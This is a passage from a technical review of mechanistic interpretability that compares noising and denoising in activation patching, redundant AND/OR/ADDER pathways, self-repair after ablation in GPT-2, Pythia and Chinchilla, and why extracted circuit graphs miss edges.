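Path cancellation differs from redundancy because one cause acts along opposing routes. In the three-variable model, X1 has no total effect on X3 in any context, but holding X2 fixed reveals the direct arrow. Redundant causes act in the same direction, and each one's effect disappears only while the other is available. Holding the second cause at its current value doesn't reveal the first one's effect if that value is "on".

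### What noising and denoising find

The table shows what happens when a researcher changes only A. Both inputs are on in the normal run and off in the corrupted run.

| Rule | Normal run | A switched off (noising) | Corrupted run | A switched on (denoising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = A OR B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y = A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y = A + B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When two inputs combine through OR, noising reveals neither input and denoising reveals both. When they combine through AND, noising reveals both and denoising reveals neither. When their effects add, either method shows each input's share of the total effect.

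*How to use and interpret activation patching* illustrates the AND case with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron detects the combination and promotes "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head has no effect while "Peace" is corrupted.

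Real activations are seldom just on or off, but a response that flattens out as its input grows can have the same effect as OR. Suppose B is a logistic function of its total input, which is −4 with both sources off, and each source adds 6. B is then 0.02 with neither source, 0.88 with one and almost exactly 1 with both. Denoising one source when both are off raises B by 0.86, while noising one when both are on lowers it by only 0.12.

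Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that a component's noising effect equals its denoising effect plus an interaction term. This term measures how much the component's effect depends on the rest of the network. In the table, it is −1 for OR, +1 for AND and 0 for addition.

They then ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads by each effect. On a subject-verb agreement task, the two rankings correlated at 0.996. On IOI, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, it fell as low as 0.15. The interaction tends to be larger when the corrupted prompt differs more from the original, so the choice of corrupted prompt partly determines which heads look important.

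The noising and denoising rankings both missed known members of the IOI circuit. Noising gave the backup name movers low scores, and denoising gave the duplicate token and previous token heads scores near zero. Tests on compiled transformers would probably not expose these errors, because the interaction was negligible for every component in 99 of the 129 compiled programs that Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked.

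Using both methods together can still miss causes. Suppose Y is on whenever at least two of A, B and C are on. Switching one off in the normal run leaves two on, so Y stays on. Switching one on in the corrupted run gives only one, so Y stays off. Both methods would miss all three causes, and the interaction term for each would also be zero.

### Which assumption fails

An ablation can fail to change the output even when faithfulness holds. Suppose A and B are each on for half of all inputs, independently, and Y = A OR B. Y is always on when A is on but only half the time when A is off, so Y depends on A and, by symmetry, on B. The distribution is faithful to the graph A→Y←B because its only independence is the one the graph implies, between A and B. Intervention faithfulness also holds, since switching A off on every input lowers the share of inputs with Y on from 75% to 50%.

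A researcher who ablates A only on inputs where both are on will still see no effect. It is a mistake to assume that an influence must show up in every context, and narrow sets of prompts make this mistake more likely. In an example from Mueller, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both promote country names. The neurons look interchangeable on questions that contain both kinds of term. More varied text would include cases where only one neuron is active, and ablating it would then have a visible effect.

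Faithfulness also fails if A and B *always* agree. As with the exact copies C1 and C2, Y is then independent of A given B, and of B given A, even though A and B both have arrows into Y.

Switching A off now changes nothing on any input. Intervention faithfulness therefore fails for this ablation, and so does the weaker intervention-immediacy version, which requires a response whenever an arrow is the only path between two variables. Switching A on for every input changes Y wherever both causes were off, so the failure depends on whether the intervention switches A on or off.

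Two causes can hide each other almost as well when they agree on most inputs as when they agree on all of them. Suppose either A or B is enough to turn Y on. Both are on for 47.5% of inputs, both are off for 47.5%, and each is on alone for 2.5%. Ablating A changes Y for only 2.5% of inputs, an effect that most thresholds would discard. Forcing A on changes Y for the 47.5% of inputs where both are off.

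### AND, OR and ADDER gates in GPT-2 small

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the difference between noising and denoising to classify edges. It treats a component and its inputs as an AND gate if the component needs all the inputs, an OR gate if any one is enough, and an ADDER gate if their contributions add up.

They first built a one-layer transformer with two heads, so that they knew the right answer. The usual noising form of ACDC found both heads in the AND and ADDER versions, but only one in the OR version. When ACDC tests the first edge in the OR version, the output doesn't change, so ACDC deletes that edge permanently. The second edge now carries the whole effect, so ACDC keeps it. Testing the edges in the opposite order would keep the first edge instead. This may be one reason Conmy and colleagues got different graphs when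 they changed the order.

EdgePruning, which learns which edges to keep, also found only one of the two heads, and which one depended on its starting values. EAP, which estimates each edge's effect from gradients while leaving all other edges intact, found neither.

Chen and colleagues extracted two graphs of about the same size from GPT-2 small, one by noising and one by denoising. They labelled edges found only by noising as AND, edges found only by denoising as OR, and edges found by both as ADDER. To get a combined graph, they added the two errors. Their version of ACDC, for example, deletes an edge only if the total increase in error across both runs is below the threshold. The tasks were IOI, completing a range of years, and choosing the right pronoun after phrases such as "Many girls insulted".

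The share of each gate depended on the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges. EAP and EdgePruning found far fewer OR edges, and EdgePruning found few AND edges too, so these figures don't measure how much of GPT-2 small is redundant. The balance between AND and OR may also be partly by construction, because two graphs with the same number of edges must each have the same number of edges that the other lacks.

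On the IOI task, the OR inputs nearly always came from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND inputs usually came from heads with different functions. This is the pattern redundancy and cooperation should produce, and it is better evidence for the labels than the shares are.

Chen and colleagues measured completeness by deleting a graph from the network and checking how badly the network then performed the task. If the graph contains only one of two OR edges, the other remains in the network and can take its place. At six sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges, deleting a combined graph hurt performance more than deleting a noising graph with the same number of edges. The difference was largest for EAP, as the toy model would suggest.

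The combined graphs also varied less between runs. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 graphs with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair disagreed. For IOI graphs with 1,000 edges, the combined method reduced the average disagreement by about 22 edges with ACDC, 90 with EdgePruning and 5 with EAP. Missing OR edges can therefore explain some of the variation between extracted graphs.

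Circuit fidelity hardly improved, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it difficult to show that their graphs are better. Their theory predicts so little improvement because a graph needs only one edge from each OR gate to reproduce the output. A high fidelity score is therefore no evidence that the graph contains the gate's other edges.

The three gates are also a simplification, because they don't include NOT, which preemption requires, and none of them describes a component that needs any two of three inputs. *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simplifies further by treating every ADDER as an AND or an OR. It uses the gates to decide which neurons to edit when removing harmful knowledge from models with 7 billion parameters. The gate type affects this choice because breaking one input is enough to disable an AND gate, while disabling an OR gate requires breaking all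 of its inputs.

### Ablating fifteen features at once

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) reports an experiment that appears to show much redundancy in the IOI task. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on GPT-2 small's layer-9 activations at the end of IOI sentences. The sentences used 16 names, and each name had at least one feature that was much more active when that name was the right answer than when it was the wrong one.

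Ablating one of the ten most selective features lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on average when its name was the answer, and had almost no effect otherwise. Munigety then ablated the most selective features together:

| Features ablated | Mean logit difference | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 3 | 3.54 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
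| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

Munigety concludes from the small drop that the network has redundant pathways for the task, but a simpler explanation is that most of the ablated features are irrelevant to any given sentence. The first ten features belong to ten different names. If the 16 names are equally common as answers, ablating those ten features should affect ten sentences in sixteen. With an effect of 0.67 on each, the mean should fall by 0.42, to 3.29. The measured mean was 3.32, so there is no sign that the ten features compensate for one another.

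The result shows that GPT-2 small can usually name the right person without that name's most selective feature, so something else must carry the name, but it need not be redundant in the sense of OR. The fifteen features account for only 31% of the variance in the activations, and some of the remainder may simply add to the same logit. Heads in layers 10 and 11 can also copy the name again from earlier in the sentence. A better test would pick one name, ablate every feature that carries it, and check whether the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects.

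### How much ablation misses

Mueller argues that methods that ablate one component at a time probably find a much smaller share of the real causes than researchers expect, though it is unclear how many they miss. An MLP layer has thousands of neurons acting at once, and some are likely to have similar effects. Networks can also lose many of their weights with little harm. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, ablation will consistently underestimate the more redundant kinds.

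Pruned networks are weak evidence of redundancy, because a network can also keep working after losing parts that had no effect. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add, so ablating one still produces a smaller but measurable change.

Later experiments show that heads whose effects add together can easily look redundant. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied what happens when a picture contradicts a model's general knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads promote the answer from general knowledge. In 85.5% of the examples where ablating all 21 changed the model's answer, no single ablation changed it. But single ablations still reduced the general-knowledge answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, so a researcher who counted only changed answers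 would miss heads that measuring logits would reveal. In PaliGemma 3B, the corresponding share was 35.3%, and one head accounted for most of the group's effect.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested three small models on questions that require two steps. For example, the answer to one question about *The Lion King* is Scar, but reaching it first requires identifying Simba. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and, for each of their 4,096 subsets, replaced the activations with those from a question whose answer is the intermediate one, such as Simba. Replacing all 12 made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neurons in common each had the same effect.

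The effects were close to additive, even though this looks like overdetermination. The sum of the single-neuron effects, scaled down by about a fifth, predicted most of the variation between subsets. If the right answer leads by 2 logits and each of two groups reduces that lead by 3, either group alone is enough to change the answer. Disjoint subsets were also more common when the model was initially less confident, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

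*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) provides better evidence of real redundancy. It describes six neurons that together support a prediction involving "an" and a vowel. With nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers ablated, removing any one of the six left the mean KL divergence between 0.06 and 0.07. Single ablations would therefore have suggested that none of the six mattered, even though removing several could disrupt the prediction. But another group, which copies text from earlier in the prompt, depended heavily on one neuron, whose removal raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

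*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tested for backup circuits by extracting a graph of how models represent whether something is alive, deleting the graph's edges, and repeating the search. In all four models, the second search recovered almost none of the behaviour. This is evidence against a single strong backup circuit, but several backups could still have masked one another's effects, because the search scores edges separately.

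Low recall is therefore a risk, but these results do not establish a single recall rate for all networks. Redundancy varies between behaviours, and some of what researchers call redundancy consists of small additive effects that a threshold removed.

### Adding signal instead of removing it

Mueller recommends testing components by ablating them when they are active and activating them when they are not. A component belongs in the graph if either test changes the behaviour. This extends denoising to cases where no suitable pair of prompts exists.

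In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) chose steering over ablation for this reason. They studied how Gemma-3-4B-IT represents its usual assistant character and other roles. In a preliminary check, ablating one feature rarely changed the behaviour they already associated with it. They suggest that other features carried the same information, or that the model recovered it from other tokens. They therefore added each feature's direction to the residual stream, at twice the feature's highest recorded activation, and also subtracted it. They argue that steering avoids the problem of redundancy because it adds a signal instead of removing one of several copies.

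Steering a feature can reveal a redundant cause only on prompts where the model doesn't already show the behaviour. If Y = A OR B and B is already on, adding more of A does nothing, so steering can fail for the same reason as ablation.

A more serious weakness is that steering can show that a feature is able to affect an output without showing whether it normally does. In the preemption example, switching on the spare in a corrupted run produces Y, although the spare contributes nothing to Y in the normal run. A feature that never becomes active on the relevant prompts could also pass the test. The resulting arrow would describe a possible influence, which helps predict what happens if the primary component fails, but it would be wrong as an explanation of a particular output.

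Strong steering can also push the network into states it would never reach by itself. Danilov and colleagues checked for this by steering with 50 random directions at each of three layers. A direction passed if it had a consistent effect in at least two groups of prompts, the same criterion they had used for real features. In the earliest layer 36 of the 50 random directions passed, compared with 30 in the middle layer and 20 in the latest. A consistent change in the output is therefore poor evidence that a feature has a role in the network.

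The kind of change was more informative. Between 69% and 85% of the random directions that passed had no clear theme, compared with 21% to 26% of the real features. None of the random directions made the model act more like an assistant, whereas a few of the real features did.

Denoising is usually a milder test because it inserts a value that the component takes on another prompt. It can still combine that value with activations that would not normally occur with it, and it has the same trouble distinguishing a spare cause from an active one.

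## Self-repair after a component is removed

The backup name movers in the IOI circuit contribute more to the correct name after the name movers are ablated. Researchers call it self-repair when later components change their contributions after an ablation and make up for part of the lost effect. This could happen because a later component switches on when the signal disappears, or because it was already opposing the signal, so that removing the signal also removes the opposition.

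### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the ablated component's direct effect:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, and a researcher replaces its output with one that adds nothing. If nothing else changed, the logit would fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network has restored 60% of the head's direct contribution. Negative self-repair for a helpful head means that later components did worse without it, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage.

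The formula is the total effect of the ablation minus its direct effect, so it measures the effect that reaches the output through later computation. In the three-variable model, lowering X1 by 1 has a direct effect of −0.4 on X3 and a total effect of 0. The self-repair score is therefore 0.4, although nothing in the model switches on. A positive score shows that an indirect effect opposes the direct one, but it doesn't explain why this happens.

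### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

The first known example was the backup name movers, which Wang and colleagues found in 2022. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the knockout of the name movers and found that the logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The backup heads were therefore already contributing a little before the knockout.

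*The Hydra Effect* showed that self-repair is not limited to GPT-2 small or to names. It studied a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each layer, the researchers calculated its direct effect on the logit of the model's top prediction. They then ablated the layer by substituting its activations from 15 other prompts, and measured the total effect on that logit.

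The researchers expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablating a layer removes its own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that use it. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller because later layers changed in two ways. A later attention layer sometimes contributed more, as layer 20 did when the researchers ablated attention layer 18. Late MLP layers, which had been lowering the logit of the top prediction, also lowered it less.

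These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation tracked a layer's direct effect most closely at attention layer 23, where a linear fit between the two explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the compensation there came from MLP layers reducing the logit less than they had before the removal.

Self-repair occurs in Chinchilla, which was trained without dropout, so Wang and colleagues' guess that dropout causes it cannot be the general explanation. Researchers studying self-repair in Chinchilla conjectured that training may occasionally break components by itself and so favour networks that tolerate the damage.

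They also described two toy circuits that would make an ablation look harmless. In both, a component x normally carries an input u, and the output is x plus the response of a later component:

- In erasure, the response is always −x, so the output is 0 with or without the ablation.
- In true self-repair, the response is 0 while x equals u, and u otherwise, so the output stays at u.

Erasure is path cancellation, while the second circuit contains a switch. Chinchilla's MLP layers resemble erasure, and its attention layers look more like the circuit with a switch. One ablation cannot confirm that the attention layers contain a switch, because a contribution that rises from 1 to 2 might have risen suddenly, as it would with a switch, or in proportion to the missing signal.

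### Single heads, normalisation and erasing neurons

Removing a whole attention layer is drastic, so Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads, and they used general text rather than one task. They tested Pythia-1B on a million tokens from its own training data and ran similar tests on other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

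Some of the repair turned out to involve no head or neuron at all. Before calculating the logits, a transformer divides the final vector by a scale factor, S, that is proportional to the vector's length. This is the final LayerNorm, or a simpler variant of it. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges everything that remains. If S′ is the scale factor after the ablation and no later component responds, the logit changes by

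Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 and the second is 1.02 × −0.5 = −0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, which means the 2% change in scale produced 0.29 logits of self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda checked this with head 11.2 of Pythia-160M. The head is in the last layer, and Pythia's attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so only the normalisation comes after it. On the tokens where the head mattered most, S/S′ exceeded 1 in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, 99% when they replaced it with its average output, and 100% when they replaced it with zero.

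This opposition also exists in the intact network, although it looks like a side effect of ablation. The head's output lengthens the vector, so normalization shrinks every other contribution. The head therefore raises the correct logit along one path and lowers it along another, which runs through the normalization scale factor. Most extracted graphs have no node for that factor.

Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate LayerNorm's share at 30%. For each token, they divided the repair due to LayerNorm by the head's direct effect and limited the result to between 0 and 100%, then averaged the results. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the same 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. They advise treating the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement.

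Their second mechanism is anti-erasure, in which a later component counteracts an earlier one and stops doing so when the earlier one is removed, as happens with head 10.7. In the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M, the neuron that compensated most for the loss of head 10.11 typically had a negative effect before the ablation and a less negative one afterwards.

A few neurons can account for much of the self-repair. In Llama-7B, the top neuron out of 11,008 made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten with the strongest repair effect on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, and Rushing and Nanda declined to give an overall share for anti-erasure because small changes to the method would have altered it. They concluded that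 self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

The iterative inference hypothesis is a tentative explanation for self-repair. It proposes that several layers can do the same job, and each corrects the remaining error in the prediction. When an early head moves a name to the output, it also removes the cue that would make later heads do the same. If the early head is ablated, the cue stays in place and a later head responds to it by moving the name.

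Two experiments fit this account. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to move the name. And the more of head 21.1's output they added back into its own input in GPT-2 Medium, the less the head contributed. But they saw no sign of self-repair for previous token heads or induction heads, so the hypothesis probably doesn't apply to every type of head.

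### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. They say earlier studies could not find it because an ablation tests only one setting of the removed signal, so they vary the signal in steps instead.

In Ahmad and colleagues' main task, a model judges whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact it asserts. The score, called the verdict margin, is the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's. They used four instruction-tuned models: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In each model, they found a "core" of one or two MLP neurons that accounts for slightly more than half of the verdict.

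Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint, 4, gives no information about which of the two the model has read. The dose, λ, locates any activation relative to these values. It is +1 at the neuron's normal value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the partner's value. For an activation v,

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is the midpoint and Δ is the partner's activation minus the normal one.

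The formula shows that an ordinary ablation gives little control over the dose. On the true statement, Δ is −4, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of 2 × 4/(−4) = −2, which more than reverses the signal. On the false statement, Δ is +4, so the same ablation gives a dose of +2, which doubles the signal.

Replacing the activation with its average gives a dose near 0 overall, but the dose can be large for a pair whose activations are close together, and its magnitude reached 5.1 in the study. Using the value from a randomly chosen statement gives a dose of about +1 or −1 with equal probability, if the pool contains equal numbers of true and false statements.

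To find out what a later direction contributes at each dose, Ahmad and colleagues nest one intervention inside another. (A direction here is a neuron, or one part of what a head or MLP layer writes.) The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a statement with the core set to the chosen dose, and record the verdict margin.
2. Run the partner statement with its core at the same dose, measured from the partner's own normal value, and record the later direction's activation.
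3. Repeat the first run, replacing the later direction's activation with the recorded one.
4. Subtract the new verdict margin from the first.

The result, E, is positive if the direction supports the right answer at that dose and negative if the direction opposes that answer. The core has the same value in both runs on the original statement, so its direct contribution cancels out. E still includes the later direction's influence on everything after it, so E is a total effect.

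Ahmad and colleagues find that, for most of the directions they tested, E follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is what the direction contributes when the core's signal is neutral. The slope γ measures how strongly that signal changes the contribution. A counterweight is a direction with a negative slope, and a relay is one with a positive slope.

The table compares a counterweight with own = 1 and γ = −3 to an imaginary switch. The switch stays at −2 while any of the normal signal remains and jumps to +1 when none remains.

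| Dose | Counterweight | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −2 | −2 |
| +½ | −0.5 | −2 |
| 0 (neutral) | +1 | +1 |
| −½ | +2.5 | +1 |
| −1 (reversed) | +4 | +1 |

The counterweight has followed the same rule throughout, but someone who compared only the intact model with the neutral one would see −2 become +1 in both columns and would naturally conclude that the network had recruited the component.

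If the core also adds 5 to the margin directly in the intact model and nothing when neutral, the margin falls from 5 − 2 = 3 to 0 + 1 = 1, a drop of 2 instead of 5. The self-repair is therefore 3, which equals the slope. This is path cancellation, because the core's signal adds 5 along its direct path and subtracts 3 along the path through the counterweight.

### How well the law fits

Ahmad and colleagues chose directions without running the models, by searching the weights for directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Of these, 81 came after the core and so could respond to it. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cutoff.

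They fitted each line using doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at these new doses, depending on the model. This is strong evidence that the response is gradual, but weaker evidence that it is a straight line, because the new doses lie between the old ones, where any smooth curve would fit fairly well. A quadratic curve reduced the squared error about sixfold, and joining neighbouring measurements reduced it about fourfold. But the curvature was small, and allowing for it barely changed the slopes.

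The worked example is more dramatic than the real cases. Ahmad and colleagues feature one counterweight from each of four models, and at dose 0 all four still opposed the right answer, though less than before. The counterweights began to support it only when the core carried a reversed signal, and in Qwen only beyond a dose of −1. Doses beyond −1 are outside both the range of natural activations and the range where the law holds, and the responses level off there.

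The weights also provide some support for the law. Directions whose input weights align with the core's output weights tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The alignment does not predict a slope's sign. It also correlates about as strongly with a direction's contribution in the intact model as with its slope, so it is not specific evidence for the law.

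Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three leading counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues checked, from Llama, Gemma and Qwen. It also could not have changed the sign of a contribution, because rescaling multiplies everything by a positive number. Rushing and Nanda's figure is higher, at 30%, but it concerns a different intervention. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's activation with another value, which need not shorten the final vector. Deleting a component usually does shorten it, and they say that their result does not carry over to deletion.

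### The IOI heads on the dose axis

Ahmad and colleagues had chosen the components in the true-or-false experiment themselves, so they repeated the experiment on the IOI circuit, where Wang and colleagues had already identified the heads. They used name mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and swapped the two names to create pairs of prompts. Ten of the circuit's heads are in layers 10 and 11, where they can respond to the core.

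Seven of the ten heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Negative name mover 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by head 11.2 at −0.13. Ahmad and colleagues class five of the seven, including 11.2, as backup name movers. Two other backup name movers hardly responded.

The remaining head, negative name mover 11.10, had a curved response. When Ahmad and colleagues also controlled head 10.7, the response became nearly straight, and the R² of a linear fit rose from 0.41 to 0.97. Head 11.10 had apparently been responding to the name movers largely through head 10.7.

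These results support the counterweight reading of the IOI circuit, but the word "counterweight" can be misleading for the backup heads. A negative slope means that a head contributes more as the name movers' signal falls, not that it opposes the right answer in the intact model. A head with own = 1 and γ = −0.3 contributes 0.7 normally and 1 when the signal is neutral, so it helps in both cases. Gong and colleagues' measurements suggest that the backup heads, taken together, behave like this. Such a head is still a backup, even though its response follows a fixed line.

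### Switches or counterweights

If a backup switches on only after an ablation, the ablation has changed which mechanism produces the output. A graph of the intact network can then omit the backup and still be right about normal behaviour, but it will make wrong predictions about the ablated network. If the component is instead opposed by a path that is active all the time, a graph that omits that path is wrong about the intact network too.

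The network's equations stay the same in both cases. Later components apply the same weights to different inputs, and the removed component normally inhibits the later one's contribution, just as the primary component keeps the spare off in the earlier preemption example. The two cases differ in how the later component responds to a *small* loss of signal. A counterweight changes in proportion to the loss, while a switch doesn't change until the loss is large enough.

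On this test, there is good evidence that components that suppress the right answer in the intact model act as counterweights. These include head 10.7, the erasing neurons in Pythia and the late MLP layers in Chinchilla. The directions in the true-or-false task also responded at half doses, where the switch in the table would not. Gong and colleagues found that the IOI backups responded more as they removed more of the three name movers. This fits a proportional response, but several switches with different thresholds could produce the same pattern.

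In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) put the claim that counterweights explain everything to a harder test. In six Pythia models of different sizes, they ablated heads that retrieve the right name in the IOI task and split the repair exactly into its sources. They adjusted each ablation to remove a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits. The "suppressors" in the table are the two heads in each model that best fit the description of copy suppression.

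| Pythia model | Removed | Restored by suppressors | By other heads | By MLP layers | By normalisation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
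| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

In the 410M model, relaxed suppression accounted for most of the repair. In the 1B and 1.4B models, the suppressors contributed essentially nothing, and other heads made up for all of the loss or more. The well-known suppressing heads therefore cannot account for self-repair in general. This does not prove that the other heads switched on, because Gupta and colleagues grouped heads by type, not by whether they had opposed the right answer before the removal. Some of the other heads may also have been opposing it.

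In another experiment, they removed the retrieval heads' output only from the inputs of selected later heads. The suppressors responded by suppressing less. The backup heads contributed about as much as before this cut or slightly less, although they had contributed more after the full ablation. They must therefore respond to some other change in the ablated network, and not directly to the missing signal. That change could still reach them through a chain of standing connections, as it reached head 11.10 through 10.7.

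Gupta and colleagues also confirmed that the backup response reduces the final loss. When they held the responding heads at their normal outputs, the loss grew in all six models. In the 12B model it grew by 0.30 logits, although the other heads' net response had restored only 0.07. The difference may arise because heads in the larger model respond in opposite directions and partly cancel one another, but the researchers have not tested this.

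The three smallest models recovered everything they had lost, while the two largest recovered about a third. Ablating a single group of heads may therefore be less misleading in large models, at least for this task. Size is unlikely to be the only factor, because Chinchilla 7B recovered about 70% in its middle layers on factual prompts when researchers removed a whole attention layer.

The counterweight reading therefore explains an important part of self-repair, but Ahmad and colleagues go too far in calling it the single explanation. They themselves say that normalisation is still a source of repair after deletion. It accounts for about 14% of the total repair in Pythia-410M, according to Gupta and colleagues. Ahmad and colleagues also measured later directions one at a time. In Gemma, at a dose of −1, one neuron restored 17% of the lost margin on true statements and 25% on false ones.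 That is a large effect for a single neuron, but it doesn't show how much of all self-repair the law covers.

The law's scope is narrow in other ways. Most of the evidence comes from one task with two possible answers, read at a single token. The IOI test adds only ten heads in one small model. Ahmad and colleagues selected directions that write words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about the network as a whole. The straight line holds only for doses between −1 and +1, and ordinary ablations can fall well outside that range, as replacing head 9.6 in GPT-2 small with its average output did on 40% of prompt pairs.

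Their method could also miss a true switch, a component that hardly responds to small changes and becomes active only after a large one. Its slope would be near zero within the tested range, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule one out. The 1B and 1.4B Pythia models would be good candidates for testing this, because heads other than the known suppressors do nearly all the repair in them. Reducing the retrieval signal in small steps would show whether those heads respond from the start or only after most of the signal is gone.

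## How often real graphs miss edges

Finding backups and cancelled effects in particular circuits doesn't show how common they are. A path between two units (components or features) is "working" if a change sent along it alone, with everything else held fixed, alters the second unit by more than a stated minimum. The violation rate is the share of pairs with a working path in which the first unit's measured effect on the second falls below the graph's threshold. The 7.6% calculated earlier for random coefficients is such a rate, but it covers only direct arrows.

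Someone who relies on a missing arrow needs to know what share of missing arrows are wrong, rather than the violation rate. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 pairs and the violation rate is 8%. If 100 pairs have a working path, the graph misses 8 of them, and fewer than 1% of its 908 missing arrows are wrong. If 900 pairs have a working path, it misses 72, and 42% of its 172 missing arrows are wrong. Transformers may be closer to the second case, because almost every component can use the outputs of earlier ones.

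A network's violation rate depends on how it is measured. Raising the threshold for counting an effect raises the rate, noising and denoising miss different causes, and a narrow set of prompts can leave a redundant cause always masked by another. The rate also depends on the size of the units. A single ablation reveals the shared effect of two redundant heads if they are treated as one unit, but grouping heads with opposing effects can hide both.

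### Three reasons for a missing edge

Suppose that a graph keeps effects above 0.5 and has no edge from A to B, although A influences B. This could happen in three ways:

- **Faithfulness failure.** A adds 0.8 to B directly and subtracts 0.8 through C. Ablating A doesn't change B, so lowering the threshold wouldn't help.
- **High threshold.** A adds 0.3 to B along a single path. Ablation measures this correctly, and the researcher discards it.
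- **Approximation error.** Ablating A would lower B by 0.98, but the researcher estimates the effect from a gradient and gets 0.02. This happens if B is a logistic function whose input is 6 with A and −4 without it, because the curve is almost flat at 6.

Running the real ablation reveals edges missed because of approximation error, and checking the results before thresholding reveals edges missed because the threshold was too high. Neither check reveals an edge when the paths behind it cancel exactly. If the paths nearly cancel, a lower threshold would recover the edge, but the measured effect would greatly understate their strength.

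Most published comparisons of graphs mix these causes together, so a large number of missing edges says little about faithfulness by itself.

### Tracing every feature in one layer

The largest feature graph comes from *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, which ablated 4,065 features in layer 5 of Geneformer and recorded the responses in layers 6, 11 and 17. Using the same two thresholds as Kendiukhov's earlier study (half a standard deviation and 70% agreement between cells), it found 1,393,850 edges, an average of 343 per source feature, with only eight features having none.

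Each of the three later layers has 4,608 features, so the experiment covered about 56 million pairs and drew an edge for 2.5% of them. The other 97.5% don't give us a violation rate, because nobody knows how many of those pairs have a working path.

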